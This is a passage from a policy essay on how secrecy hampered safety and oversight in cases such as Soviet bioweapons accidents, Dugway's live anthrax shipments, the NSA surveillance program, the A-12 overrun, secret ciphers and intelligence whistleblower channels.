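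If Alibek's account of the handover is right, haste and a poor routine caused the release, and the same thing could have happened in an ordinary factory. Secrecy did more harm afterwards, when it kept doctors from learning what they were treating. It has also blocked investigation of the cause. Meselson and colleagues could show where the anthrax came from but not what the staff had been doing or what went wrong. It is not publicly known whether other Soviet plants with similar equipment were ever warned.

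### Smallpox at Aralsk

Eight years earlier, ten people had caught smallpox in Aralsk, a city of about 50,000 on the Aral Sea in Soviet Kazakhstan, and three had died. The Soviet Union had not reported a case since 1961, and it did not report these to the World Health Organization (WHO), although an international agreement required it to. The outbreak remained unknown abroad for 30 years, until a Kazakh scientist gave the secret official report to Tucker and Zilinskas's research centre, which translated and published it.

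The first patient was a 24-year-old fisheries scientist who had just spent several weeks on a research ship. Her doctor prescribed antibiotics and aspirin without reaching a diagnosis. Another doctor thought her younger brother had hives. Hospital staff recognised smallpox on 21 September, about six weeks after she fell ill. Health workers then responded quickly, vaccinating nearly 50,000 people in about two weeks, isolating hundreds and stopping almost all travel in or out of the city.

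The first patient in the 1971 smallpox outbreak in Aralsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, had recently returned from a voyage on a research ship, and how she caught the virus is disputed. The official report suggested that she caught it in one of the ports where the ship called. But the ship had also sailed near Vozrozhdeniye Island, where the Soviet military tested biological weapons in the open air. In a 2002 telephone call, she told Alan Zelicoff, a physician at Sandia National Laboratories, that the crew had not allowed women ashore. She also said that she fell ill around 11 August, after coming home, rather than on 6 August as the report claimed. Smallpox usually appears about 13 days after infection, so her account would place the infection in the last days of July. The ship was probably just south of the island then, and the wind there usually blows from the north, so it could have carried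 the virus to the ship.

Pyotr Burgasov, a former Soviet chief sanitary physician, had already described such an accident to a Moscow newspaper in 2001. He said the ship had come within 15 kilometres of the island, though the military had forbidden ships to come within 40. He told Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, who ordered him to say nothing more about it.

Burgasov was a poor witness because he had helped spread the meat story about Sverdlovsk and wrongly claimed that everyone infected at Aralsk had died. In a commentary that Tucker and Zilinskas collected, the epidemiologist Jack Woodall found the evidence insufficient to choose between a weapons test and infection in a port. Smallpox was then spreading from Afghanistan into neighbouring countries. The official report also mentioned a shipmate who had fallen ill a day before the scientist, though she did not recall this. Woodall doubted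 that the virus could have stayed infectious over such a distance with 1971 technology. He also rejected Zelicoff's view that official silence suggested a sinister cause, because Soviet officials routinely concealed epidemics.

Other commentators found a test more likely. Peter Jahrling, a US Army virologist, called the circumstantial evidence compelling, and Serguei Popov, who had worked for Biopreparat, said the military had tested smallpox on the island in the early 1970s. D. A. Henderson, who had led the WHO's smallpox eradication campaign, thought Zelicoff's analysis flawed but accepted a test as a possible source. He objected mainly to the suggestion that the strain was unusually dangerous or could resist the vaccine.

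A weapons test fits the timing and the ship's route, but so does infection in a port, if her memory was wrong after 30 years. Woodall suggested looking for the ship's log, harbour records, wind data and preserved tissue, any of which might settle the question.

Secrecy did damage under either explanation. The Soviet government concealed the outbreak, which kept neighbouring republics and the WHO from watching for cases. If there was a test, the military also failed to warn local doctors, who had no reason to suspect a disease that had been absent for ten years.

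Secrecy may have kept the accident from Soviet specialists too. Zelicoff wrote that the director and deputy director of Vector, Biopreparat's main virus laboratory, said they had not known of any such test. If the test took place and they were telling the truth, the people in charge of research on this virus had never heard of the accident. But they had an obvious reason to deny knowing about it, and Vector did not yet exist in 1971.

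### Why covert programs learned slowly

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, interviewed scientists, technicians and managers from the Soviet and American programs. In her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, she argued that a program succeeds only if its people can create knowledge and pass it on, and that hiding a program makes this harder.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument depends on "tacit knowledge", meaning skills that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. Written procedures leave out small adjustments that experienced workers make without noticing, so newcomers usually have to work beside them to learn these adjustments. She gave Vector as an example in an interview with Hear This Idea, *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. Its founders recruited leading civilian virologists, who needed about five years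 to learn the work even with training from experienced staff at another site. American veterans told her that they had needed about two decades.

Compartments interfere with this kind of learning because they limit who may work together or visit another site. Such limits kept physicists away from the uranium plant at Oak Ridge during the war. Managers of covert programs must also organise the work so that outsiders won't notice it, whether or not this suits the research.

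*Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) reviews research on the Soviet and Iraqi biological weapons programs. The Soviet program combined secrecy with rigid planning, shortages and political interference. Staff concentrated on following approved procedures, and some faked their results. Soviet weapons scientists had no outside rivals who might expose a faked experiment by trying to repeat it, as can happen in open science, and their superiors wanted to report success to Moscow.

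Iraq's program started with a reasonably strong group of scientists, but Saddam Hussein's government soon replaced many of them with loyal members of the ruling Ba'ath Party. Fear of punishment then affected decisions about research. The experts who had lost their jobs could no longer point out mistakes, and their replacements had good reason to keep quiet about them. Secrecy partly explains the preference for loyal staff, because a covert program needs people who will not talk, but Saddam's government also valued loyalty in its open ministries.

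The political scientist Jacques Hymans, one of the reviewers, admired the book but thought it left open the important question of how the Soviet program achieved anything if its management was so bad for knowledge. He suggested that the program's size and many divisions may have helped by giving scientists some protection from Moscow. Iraq's scientists lacked that protection because they worked in a small program close to Saddam's inner circle. On this view, compartments can protect honest work from a bad leader as well as isolate it from good advice. Hymans also complained that the book never defined what counted as a successful program, which makes the cases hard to compare.

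The American program was secret but legal, and it still suffered from poor coordination, repeated reorganisation and low priority. This also weakens the case against covertness, because bad management can slow a program that has no need to hide its existence.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley was explaining why these programs made slow progress towards weapons, so her evidence bears less directly on safety. Still, managers who receive faked results cannot tell a working process from a failing one, and staff who are rewarded for correct paperwork have little reason to record a fault. Work that makes slow progress towards a weapon can also be dangerous. Hymans pointed out that the Sverdlovsk release, which happened while the program was still struggling to make a usable weapon, might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had blown towards the rest of the city.

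### Project Coast

South Africa's apartheid government started a covert chemical and biological weapons program, Project Coast, in 1981. Wouter Basson, an army doctor, ran it through front companies that posed as private laboratories. A committee of senior officers was supposed to supervise Basson, but its members knew little about the science and relied on him to tell them what the project was doing and needed. Because the companies existed to hide the army's purchases, auditors could not easily check what the money had bought.

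The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated abuses under apartheid, held hearings on the project in 1998. It concluded that the military command had been grossly negligent, because it approved large sums for work it did not understand and made no effort to understand. The commission also thought poorly of the science. Prosecutors later charged Basson with fraud, murder and drug offences, but a judge acquitted him on every count in 2002. The lack of supervision is therefore much better established than any theft.

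Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counted Project Coast as a failure. Hymans disagreed, noting that its main task was to supply assassination weapons to death squads linked to the government, and that it had done so. Outside reviewers might have exposed the killings as well as wasted money and weak experiments, so the people in charge had a strong reason to keep reviewers out.

In all three countries, the effects of secrecy are hard to separate from those of dictatorship or repression. Soviet officials concealed even ordinary epidemics, and South Africa's government used secrecy to hide crimes it had ordered. The American program offers a partial test of the effects of secrecy itself, because it worked on similar hazards under a government that had to answer to voters.

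### Fort Detrick's safety office

The United States ran its biological weapons program from 1943 until President Richard Nixon ended it in 1969. The main laboratory was Camp Detrick in Maryland, later renamed Fort Detrick. Arnold Wedum, a physician, directed safety there for more than two decades.

Wedum's office counted the infections that workers caught on the job and tried to find the task that had caused each one. In many cases nobody could remember an accident, so his staff tested everyday laboratory techniques and found that some released germs into the air without anyone noticing. In response, the laboratory installed enclosed cabinets, improved its ventilation and changed the techniques.

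The usual published totals for Detrick from 1943 to 1969 are 456 infections and three deaths. Two workers died of anthrax, in 1951 and 1958, and a third died of a viral disease in 1964. Other sites in the program recorded 48 infections and no deaths. Detrick's rate was below ten infections per million hours worked, or less than a one in 50 chance of infection each year for someone working 2,000 hours. This would be alarming in most jobs, but it was lower than the rates other laboratories reported at the time.

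Wedum also found ways to share what his staff learned. In April 1955, 14 people from the Army's three main biological warfare sites met at Camp Detrick to compare safety problems, and all of them needed a security clearance to attend. From 1957 the organisers added unclassified sessions, and during the 1960s they admitted other government agencies, universities, hospitals and companies. These meetings grew into the American Biological Safety Association. Wedum's staff also published their methods in ordinary scientific journals, where they could explain how to protect laboratory workers without revealing what weapons those workers were helping to make.

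Detrick's three deaths cannot fairly be compared directly with the toll at Sverdlovsk, because the Detrick figures cover workers, while most of the known victims at Sverdlovsk were civilians outside the laboratory. No similar count exists for Soviet laboratory workers, although Tucker and Zilinskas describe a Vector scientist who died after a needle accident in 1988 and a colleague who caught the same virus about two years later. Wedum also worked for the organisation whose safety he judged, so his office did not provide independent review.

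His office also did not protect the public from the Army's secret experiments. In September 1950, a Navy ship sprayed bacteria that the military considered harmless over San Francisco to study how a germ attack would spread. Soon afterwards, 11 patients at a local hospital developed infections with the same species of bacteria, and one of them, Edward Nevin, died. His doctors found the infections so unusual that they published a paper about them. Because the test stayed secret until 1976, they could not investigate a connection while they still had patients to examine. Nevin's family later sued and lost, and the link remains unproven.

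### Live anthrax from Dugway

Dugway Proving Ground, an Army test site in Utah, made a dangerous mistake for about a decade under much less secrecy. Dugway grew anthrax, killed it and sent it to laboratories developing ways to detect a biological attack. The shipments were not classified, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a civilian health agency, regulated Dugway's work with live anthrax.

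In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland found that a supposedly dead anthrax sample from Dugway could still grow. The Pentagon then tested the 33 batches that Dugway had in stock and found live anthrax in 17. Dugway's shipments had reached nearly 200 laboratories in the United States and abroad, including those that had received material second-hand. No one is known to have fallen ill, though some workers took antibiotics as a precaution.

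Dugway had tested its batches before shipping them, but it checked only a small part of each one. If a laboratory tests 5% of a batch that contains ten randomly scattered live spores, it has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of missing all ten. A clean result therefore meant much less than the staff assumed. The laboratories that received the samples trusted the paperwork and usually had no reason to check that the anthrax was dead. Pentagon reviewers also found that scientists had no agreed standard for killing anthrax or for confirming that they had done so. A separate Army investigation blamed complacency at Dugway.

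Ignorance and complacency explain this error better than secrecy does. But outsiders had access to the material, and one eventually found the fault. Officials then used Dugway's records to trace the shipments, and the Pentagon published its review within about two months. Even so, the federal program that oversees dangerous germs knew of only ten incidents between 2003 and 2015 in which laboratories had failed to kill such material completely. In 2016 Congress's auditors found 11 more.

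## What happens when reviewers are denied full access?

The Maryland laboratory that found live anthrax in Dugway's shipments could test the material directly. But reviewers of secret programs often have to rely on someone else's description, or learn about the program only after its managers have made the important decisions.

### One lawyer for the surveillance program

Soon after the 11 September 2001 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect some messages sent into and out of the United States without a court order. He renewed the authorisation about every 45 days. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 normally required an order from a special court, so the program depended on a legal argument that the president could act without one.

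Lawyers in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel normally review one another's draft legal opinions. But John Yoo was the only one of them with access to the President's Surveillance Program from October 2001 until he left the department in May 2003, according to the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) by five federal inspectors general. Yoo's superior, Jay Bybee, told the Justice Department's inspector general that he had learned of Yoo's role from the news. Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, said that President Bush personally decided every request to give access to someone who was not running the program. Attorney General John Ashcroft had access, but he approved the first authorisation on the day he was told about the program, before Yoo issued his first opinion directly about it on 2 November 2001.

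Yoo argued that Congress had never clearly said it wanted the 1978 act to limit the president's power over national security searches. But one section of the act allows surveillance without a court order for 15 days after Congress declares war, which suggests that Congress had thought about wartime and set a limit. Yoo did not mention this section or *Youngstown*, a 1952 Supreme Court decision and a leading case on the division of power between the president and Congress. He also described some of the NSA's activities inaccurately, so his opinions would not have covered them even if his legal reasoning had been sound.

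The act and the court decision were both public. Any lawyer in the office could have pointed out the omissions, but Yoo's colleagues did not know he was writing about the subject.

The errors surfaced because the staff changed. When Yoo left, the White House gave access to Patrick Philbin, who took over as the attorney general's adviser on the program. Philbin began raising concerns with Ashcroft in August 2003. He also persuaded the vice president's counsel to give access to Jack Goldsmith, who replaced Bybee in October, and in December the two men took the concerns to the White House.

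By March 2004 Ashcroft was in hospital, and his deputy, James Comey, refused to certify the program as lawful. Gonzales and the White House chief of staff went to Ashcroft's bedside to get his signature, but he refused. Bush renewed the program anyway on 11 March, with Gonzales certifying it instead. Comey and Goldsmith drafted resignation letters, and Robert Mueller, the director of the FBI, also prepared to resign. Comey and Mueller each spoke to Bush the next day. Comey recalled that Bush did not seem to have been fully informed of the department's objections, although his staff had known of them for weeks. On 17 March Bush agreed to change or stop the activities that the department considered unlawful.

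Overseers in Congress were in a weak position to help. The NSA gave members and their staff 17 briefings before the New York Times revealed the program in December 2005, and the NSA's director, Michael Hayden, said that nobody at any briefing suggested stopping it. On 10 March 2004 the White House called eight congressional leaders to an emergency meeting about the dispute, but invited nobody from the Justice Department to explain its side. Gonzales later said the leaders had agreed that the program should continue, but three of them denied it. Objections from inside the NSA, including those of Thomas Drake, an executive, had not stopped the program either.

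The Justice Department's inspector general called the reliance on one lawyer "extraordinary and inappropriate" and concluded that the White House's limits on access undermined the department's legal work. Haste explains some of the failure in the autumn of 2001, but not why it continued for the next year and a half. Yoo's broad view of presidential power probably explains some of his omissions. Giving Bybee access might not have been enough to correct them, since in August 2002 he signed an opinion on interrogation, largely drafted by Yoo, that Goldsmith withdrew in 2004. Yoo and Ashcroft did not give interviews to the inspectors general, who never learned how Yoo came to do the work alone or how hard Ashcroft tried to get him help.

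### A court that relied on the NSA's description

In May 2006 the special court also took over supervision of the NSA's bulk collection of American phone records, which showed who had called whom and when, but not what they said. Because most of the records belonged to people who weren't suspected of anything, the court allowed analysts to search them for a number only if there was a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that it was linked to particular terrorist groups.

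The court heard only from the government, and its judges knew the NSA's computer system only through the agency's reports. In those reports, the NSA described an "alert list" of phone numbers that it compared with the new records each day. Only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list in January 2009, or about one in nine, had met the court's standard, although the NSA had reported that the numbers on the list met it.

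Judge Reggie Walton of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court traced the history of this mistake in an order of 2 March 2009. In August 2006 an NSA lawyer drafted the first report on the system and asked colleagues to check that everything in it was "absolutely true". The people who knew how the list worked did not correct the draft, and the NSA repeated the false description in its reports to the court for more than two years. Some at the agency thought the court's rule applied only to archived records, not to new records checked as they arrived. Walton wrote that this interpretation "strains credulity". The NSA also admitted that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system.

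The mistake came to light on 9 January 2009, when Justice Department lawyers, who knew what the court had ordered, discussed how the list worked with the NSA staff, who knew what the computers did. Segrè had discovered the danger at Oak Ridge in much the same way, by talking to the people who ran the plant.

The NSA's director then ordered a team of engineers, lawyers and intelligence staff to review the whole system. According to the NSA (2009), the team followed the records through eight major components and 248 smaller ones and compared each with 93 requirements. It found nine more areas of concern. The agency's compliance office had never audited one database because it did not know the database existed. About 200 analysts at the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center had been able to open another database, which held search results. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse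 notes that this may have unlawfully spread information about Americans.

The NSA also had difficulty correcting its errors. Thirty-one analysts searched the phone records in April 2008 using 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked against the court's standard, without realising which records they were searching. The NSA retrained them and changed its software, but two analysts later searched with another 280 unchecked numbers. In January 2009 the agency replaced the alert list with a list of approved numbers, but about 600 of these had not had a legal review that the rules required.

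Walton let the NSA keep collecting the records but stopped routine searches until the agency could show that it would obey the rules. He wrote that the NSA had violated the safeguards so often that they had "never functioned effectively".

Secrecy from outsiders did more harm than compartments within the NSA, because the court had no opposing lawyer or independent engineer to question the agency's account. Compartments were probably not the main cause. The NSA blamed a complicated system and a lack of shared understanding among its technical, legal, intelligence and oversight staff, and large companies without state secrets also misunderstand their own software.

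Secrecy also kept anyone outside the government from arguing against the court's interpretation of the law for seven years, during which its judges approved the collection dozens of times. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the program, and civil liberties lawyers could then challenge it in open court. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that the law had never authorised it. Other judges had reached the opposite conclusion, so the secret court's interpretation was not an obvious blunder.

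### The Navy's A-12 aircraft

In 1984 the Pentagon told the Navy to develop the A-12, a carrier-based bomber that would be hard to detect by radar. It was a special access program from the start, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991). In January 1988 General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas agreed to develop it for no more than $4.777 billion and to pay any costs above that themselves. The first flight was due in June 1990.

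Because the A-12 program was classified, Wayne Abba's office at the Pentagon could not compare its costs with the work completed, as Abba recalled in *The A-12 Cost Overrun* (2026). Abba was then the Pentagon's senior analyst of contractor performance, and his office routinely made this comparison for other large contracts, often spotting overruns before the armed services reported them. The program office also did not send Navy headquarters a standard report, because the software that produced it ran on a computer in a building that was not cleared for secret work, according to Aviation Week (1990). Officials also passed on information by word of mouth instead of in writing, according to the Air & Space Forces Association's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991).

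Abba's office got access on 26 March 1990, during a Pentagon review of four major aircraft. One of his colleagues looked at the figures that day and called the contract a disaster. Gary Christle, who headed the office, checked the data and concluded that costs would exceed the ceiling by at least $1 billion, though the contractors had been saying they would stay below it. The analysts found the problem in about a day, after 26 months in which routine oversight had been impossible.

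Senior Pentagon officials did not act on the estimate. John Betti, who ran Pentagon purchasing, heard it on 4 April. He respected Christle but considered him "a new kid on the block" on the A-12, and trusted the Navy and the contractors instead. Secrecy had kept Christle from gaining experience with the program, so it weakened the warning as well as delaying it. On 26 April Defense Secretary Dick Cheney, who had heard the estimate mentioned in a briefing, told Congress that the A-12 was doing well.

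On 31 May the Navy ordered six more aircraft for $1.198 billion. The next day the contractors formally told it that the first flight would be late, that they could not absorb the overrun and that the aircraft would not meet some of its specifications. Cheney refused to bail them out, and the Navy cancelled the contract on 7 January 1991. By then the Pentagon had spent about $3 billion on the program, according to GAO. GAO reported in *A-12 Contract and Material* that the Navy's estimate of the final cost had reached $7.5 billion. The government and the contractors fought over the cancellation in court until 2014.

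Chester Paul Beach, a Navy lawyer, led an inquiry into why Cheney had received such a misleading picture. He found that many people with access had known about the trouble. In 1989 a Navy cost analyst twice warned the program manager, Captain Lawrence Elberfeld, that the contract might exceed its ceiling by as much as $200 million, but Elberfeld gave his superiors a lower figure. Staff of the Pentagon's comptroller, its chief financial officer, warned in October 1989 that the program was two years late and $500 million over, then dropped the warning because, as one of them said, "no one agreed with us".

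Senior officers also withheld bad news. In May 1990, when the contractors privately admitted that they would probably exceed the ceiling, Elberfeld wanted to brief the Navy's head of purchasing. Rear Admiral John Calvert did not want to bring that official a problem without a solution. At Calvert's direction, Elberfeld cut the briefing to two pages, and someone then cut it to one. The officers then decided not to tell the official, and Elberfeld kept quiet at the meeting.

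Beach concluded that the existing controls would have revealed the problems if people had used them properly. According to Abba, the contractors' cost systems were excellent and analysts read them correctly, but managers ignored the results. Beach still recommended fixing any gaps in oversight that security rules had caused, giving program managers better reasons to be candid, and setting up a pool of experts to carry out special reviews.

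A comparison with the C-17, an unclassified transport aircraft in the same Pentagon review, supports Beach's emphasis on management. Betti told Cheney that only the A-12 carried a cost risk, but the C-17 also ran far over its ceiling. In 1993, a later defense secretary disciplined Air Force officials for their handling of the C-17 program. Secrecy probably deprived the A-12 program of a year or more of independent warnings, but senior officials ignored the warnings they did get, so earlier ones might have changed little.

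### The plan to rescue hostages in Iran

On 24 April 1980 the United States tried to rescue 53 Americans held hostage in Tehran. Eight helicopters set out for a meeting point in the Iranian desert, and the mission required at least six. Only five were fit to continue, so the commanders called it off. As the force was leaving, a helicopter hit a transport aircraft, killing eight servicemen.

James Holloway, a retired admiral, chaired a panel of officers that studied the failure. The Joint Chiefs of Staff published an unclassified version of its findings as the *Rescue Mission Report* (1980). The panel found that nobody independent of the planners had tested the plan before it reached the Joint Chiefs. An official's memo on the findings, published by the State Department, lists this among the sources of trouble. According to the memo, the panel also thought secrecy had prevented proper coordination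 of intelligence, then training, and finally command during the mission.

The units never held a full rehearsal together. According to The Christian Science Monitor, one would probably have exposed the weaknesses in command. The weather specialists had no direct contact with the helicopter crews, who flew into unexpected dust clouds. One pilot turned back without knowing that the air was clear at the meeting point.

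A surprise raid needs secrecy, and according to the memo, Holloway's panel had been too hard on some of the precautions. But the panel judged that the planners could have taken most of the useful steps without giving the raid away if they had been more selective about what to hide. It recommended a permanent counterterrorist force and, as the State Department records, an advisory panel on special operations. A few experienced officers with no part in the planning could have looked for faults without adding much to the risk of a leak.

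### Secret ciphers and Kerckhoffs's principle

A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, usually a secret number, can read it. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist, wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains everything about it except the key. Lost equipment or a clerk who changes sides can reveal how a cipher works, and an army may need years to replace the whole system, though it can replace a stolen key in moments.

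A cipher that follows Kerckhoffs's principle should stay secure even if its design is disclosed, so its designers can publish it. A government can still keep such a cipher secret as an extra obstacle to attackers. But cryptographers came to treat years of failed public attacks as the best evidence that a cipher is strong.

In April 1993, the US government announced the Clipper chip. The chip would encrypt telephone calls, but the government would hold a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies, so that police with legal authority could listen. The chip used a cipher called Skipjack that the NSA had designed and classified. Cryptographers complained that they could not trust a cipher they were not allowed to see.

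The government responded by letting five outside experts examine Skipjack. In July 1993 they reported no significant risk that anyone would find a shortcut to break it, and said its strength did not depend on keeping the design secret. They relied heavily on the NSA's own tests and had only weeks to do the work, which gave critics reason to doubt the review.

The experts turned out to be right. The NSA declassified Skipjack in 1998, and within months Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir found an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling. That left a narrower margin of safety than many cryptographers like, but nobody has published a practical shortcut against the full cipher. Its key is now too short because computers have become faster, as the reviewers had expected.

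The fault that embarrassed the government was in another part of the Clipper system. Each encrypted message carried a block of data that let officials recover its key, and the receiving device checked this block before decrypting the message. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, tested a prototype device and found that the check was too weak, which he could do without knowing how Skipjack worked. A user could attach a false block that passed the check, and so keep the encryption while preventing officials from recovering the key.

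This flaw was in the wider system, outside the cipher itself. The five experts' July report covered only the cipher, Skipjack, and left the rest for a later study, which they never published. They had full access to Skipjack but not enough time or scope to judge the whole system. The NSA replied to Blaze that anyone who wanted to avoid wiretaps had simpler ways to do it. That was true, since a caller could encrypt a message with another cipher first, but it was also an argument against building the system. Few people bought Clipper devices, and the government eventually gave up on the plan.

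### The TETRA radio ciphers

TETRA is a radio standard that police, emergency services, armies and operators of power and transport networks use in more than 100 countries. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) introduced it in 1995 with a set of secret ciphers, which manufacturers could see only if they promised not to disclose them.

Three researchers at Midnight Blue, a small Dutch security company, recovered the ciphers from a radio they had bought. They told the Dutch authorities about several weaknesses in December 2021 and waited until July 2023 to announce them, to give manufacturers and users time to prepare. The most serious flaw made TEA1, a cipher for commercial users and for countries that could not buy the stronger versions, far weaker than its official key length suggested. Another flaw, in the rules that radios use to communicate, affected networks whichever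 of the ciphers they used. The researchers did not find a comparable weakness in TEA2, the cipher that European police forces use.

ETSI rejected the researchers' description of the weakness in TEA1 as a backdoor. It said that the designers had followed the export controls of the time, which limited the strength of encryption that companies could sell abroad. If so, the designers knew about the weakness from the start, and secrecy hid it from customers. A power company could not replace its radios or add another layer of encryption to fix a weakness it did not know about. Secrecy also kept customers from noticing that faster computers were making the cipher easier to break. In late 2023 ETSI decided to publish the ciphers.

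The flaw in the communication rules looks more like a real mistake, though it is not publicly known whether anyone had noticed it before. Outsiders could have looked for it decades earlier if they could have read the full design.

### Why ciphers allow a fairer comparison

Researchers can compare secret ciphers with published ones, but they can't do the same for hydrogen bombs because no government lets engineers build them openly. A published cipher can do the same job as a secret one, since both protect messages as long as the key stays secret. Testing a cipher also takes few resources, and other people can check a claimed break by repeating it. A secret cipher in a commercial product is likely to become public eventually, when someone takes the product apart. Outsiders can then see what the private reviewers missed and what they got right.

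Open review has a good record. In 1997 the US government invited cryptographers around the world to propose a new standard cipher. Fifteen designs entered the first round, and rival teams spent about three years trying to break one another's work in public. The winner became the Advanced Encryption Standard, and nobody has found a practical attack on its full version. In 2003 the NSA, which had many secret ciphers of its own, approved it for protecting Top Secret information.

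But experts working in secret have sometimes been far ahead of academic researchers. In the 1970s designers at IBM and the NSA strengthened an earlier encryption standard, DES, against a method of attack that academics did not publish until about 1990. Open review can also be slow. In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a well-known method for two computers to confirm each other's identity, and Gavin Lowe did not find a serious flaw in it until 1995. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that AI models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

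The comparison is limited because researchers can buy a police radio but not the equipment that protects American nuclear orders, so the secret ciphers they have broken may be worse than the ones they have never seen. The NSA also employs many specialists, whereas a small company that hides its cipher may have nobody able to check it. The skill and aims of the designers matter as much as whether they publish. Skipjack and TEA1 were both secret, and both officially had 80-bit keys. Their designers knew how strong they were, but a customer comparing the two could not tell that TEA1 was much weaker.

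## Can an insider report a danger without breaking secrecy law?

An engineer inside a classified program can lawfully report a fault, but only to a short list of people. She has signed a promise of secrecy, and describing the fault to anyone else can be a crime. The researchers who broke the TETRA ciphers could tell the authorities what they found because they had bought their radio and signed no such promise. The engineer's protection as a whistleblower, an insider who reports danger or wrongdoing outside the normal chain of command, depends on who employs her and whether her evidence is classified.

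### The official channels

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects most federal employees who report lawbreaking, gross waste or a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. The act excludes the intelligence agencies. Later laws partly filled this gap, as DeVine (2024) describes in *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*, a history written for Congress.

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 lets an employee or contractor report an "urgent concern" to Congress through the agency's inspector general, an official who investigates the agency from within. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the concern is credible. If it is, the head of the agency must send it to the congressional intelligence committees within seven more days. If the inspector general rejects it, the person who reported it may approach the committees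 directly, but must first notify the agency head and follow the head's instructions on protecting secrets.

An urgent concern can be a serious problem, abuse, violation of law or deficiency in an intelligence activity, but not a difference of opinion about public policy. The protections also exclude management disagreements. These exclusions could be a problem for an engineer who reports a danger, because disputes about safety are often about how much risk is acceptable. Pentagon officials kept old bombs on alert while waiting for better ones, and they could have called Bob Peurifoy's warnings a disagreement about policy.

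The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 did not forbid reprisals. President Obama issued the first detailed ban on them in October 2012, in Presidential Policy Directive 19. It barred agencies from punishing employees for lawful reports, including by revoking their clearances, and let employees appeal to a panel of inspectors general. Congress put these protections into law in 2014 and extended them to contractors in January 2018. Edward Snowden had said that the official channels did not protect contractors like him.

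These protections depend heavily on the agency accused of violating them. As DeVine notes, an agency head must consider the panel's recommendations but may reject them. The 2014 law gives employees no right to sue over a clearance revoked in reprisal.

### Why a lost clearance is hard to challenge

The courts had already made such lawsuits difficult in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base in Washington State, was not a whistleblower. The Navy refused him a clearance because of his criminal record and a past drinking problem, then dismissed him because his job required one. Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints about dismissal.

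The Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the board could not judge whether the Navy had been right to deny the clearance. It could check only whether the job required a clearance, whether the Navy had followed its procedures in denying one, and whether the Navy could have moved Egan to other work. The majority reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that deciding whether to grant one means predicting someone's future behaviour, a judgment that outsiders are poorly placed to second-guess.

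The reasoning makes sense for a labourer with a criminal record. But in 2000 a federal appeals court applied it to a State Department employee who said he had lost his clearance for whistleblowing. A manager who wants to remove a critic can therefore question her trustworthiness instead of her work, and the board cannot review whether the doubt is genuine. If she loses her clearance, she also loses her job and her access to the evidence.

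Some judges still hear claims that the government revoked a security clearance to punish someone for exercising a constitutional right. In December 2025 one of them temporarily blocked the Trump administration from enforcing its revocation of Mark Zaid's clearance. Zaid is a lawyer who had represented whistleblowers.

### The channels in 2026

The rules were still in force in 2026, but the people who apply them had less job security. President Trump had fired nearly 20 inspectors general, and funding for the council that coordinates their work had been put on hold, according to Government Executive's *Who watches the watchdogs?* (2026). In September 2025, a federal judge found that he had fired a group of them unlawfully because he had not given Congress the required notice, but she did not reinstate them.

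According to its *Semiannual Report* (2026), the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community received seven urgent-concern complaints through the 1998 route between October 2025 and March 2026 and sent none of them to Congress. The office decided that three did not meet the definition of an urgent concern and that two came from people who were not eligible to use the process. One person withdrew their complaint, and one case was still open. None of the six complaints the report described concerned a technical hazard.

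One complainant alleged that a defence contractor was using Top Secret material in products it sold to foreign militaries. The complainant was ineligible because his or her employer was neither an intelligence agency nor a contractor for one, so the office referred the matter elsewhere. Staff at an AI company doing classified work for another part of government could face the same obstacle.

The office rejected another complaint partly because the complainant had no first-hand knowledge of officials' intent and no supporting documents. It received more evidence after the 14-day deadline. Compartments make such gaps in evidence more likely.

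The inspector general also has trouble getting evidence. The law entitles him to direct access to everything, however secret, but the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community reported "substantive delays" and said it often had to request records from units that might be led by the people under investigation. The office still learns about complaints in other agencies from reports that staff compile by hand, and only a few agencies take part. If engineers in two agencies reported the same fault, it is possible that nobody would connect the two reports.

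A complaint against Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, had to go through a process she oversaw. Whistleblower Aid (2026), which represented the complainant, says its client filed one page in mid-April 2025 and left out all compartmented information because the client did not know who would read it. One allegation was that Gabbard had restricted access to intelligence for political reasons. Newsday reported that in June the acting inspector general found that this claim did not appear credible and could not assess a second one, about the general counsel of Gabbard's office. The complainant could still go to Congress, but first needed security instructions from Gabbard or her office.

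The complaint reached congressional leaders in early February 2026, shortly after a newspaper wrote about it (CBS News, *DNI whistleblower complaint includes details about intercept of call between foreign nationals*). The new inspector general, Christopher Fox, blamed the delay on the complaint's complexity, a government shutdown and the change of inspectors general (Washington Examiner, *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for ‘political purposes’*). These reasons are plausible, but Fox had been Gabbard's adviser a few months before he took the post. Greenblatt, a former inspector general, wrote in *Statement on National Security Agency Whistleblower Matter* that such appointments give Congress and the public reason to doubt the work of an inspector general's office.

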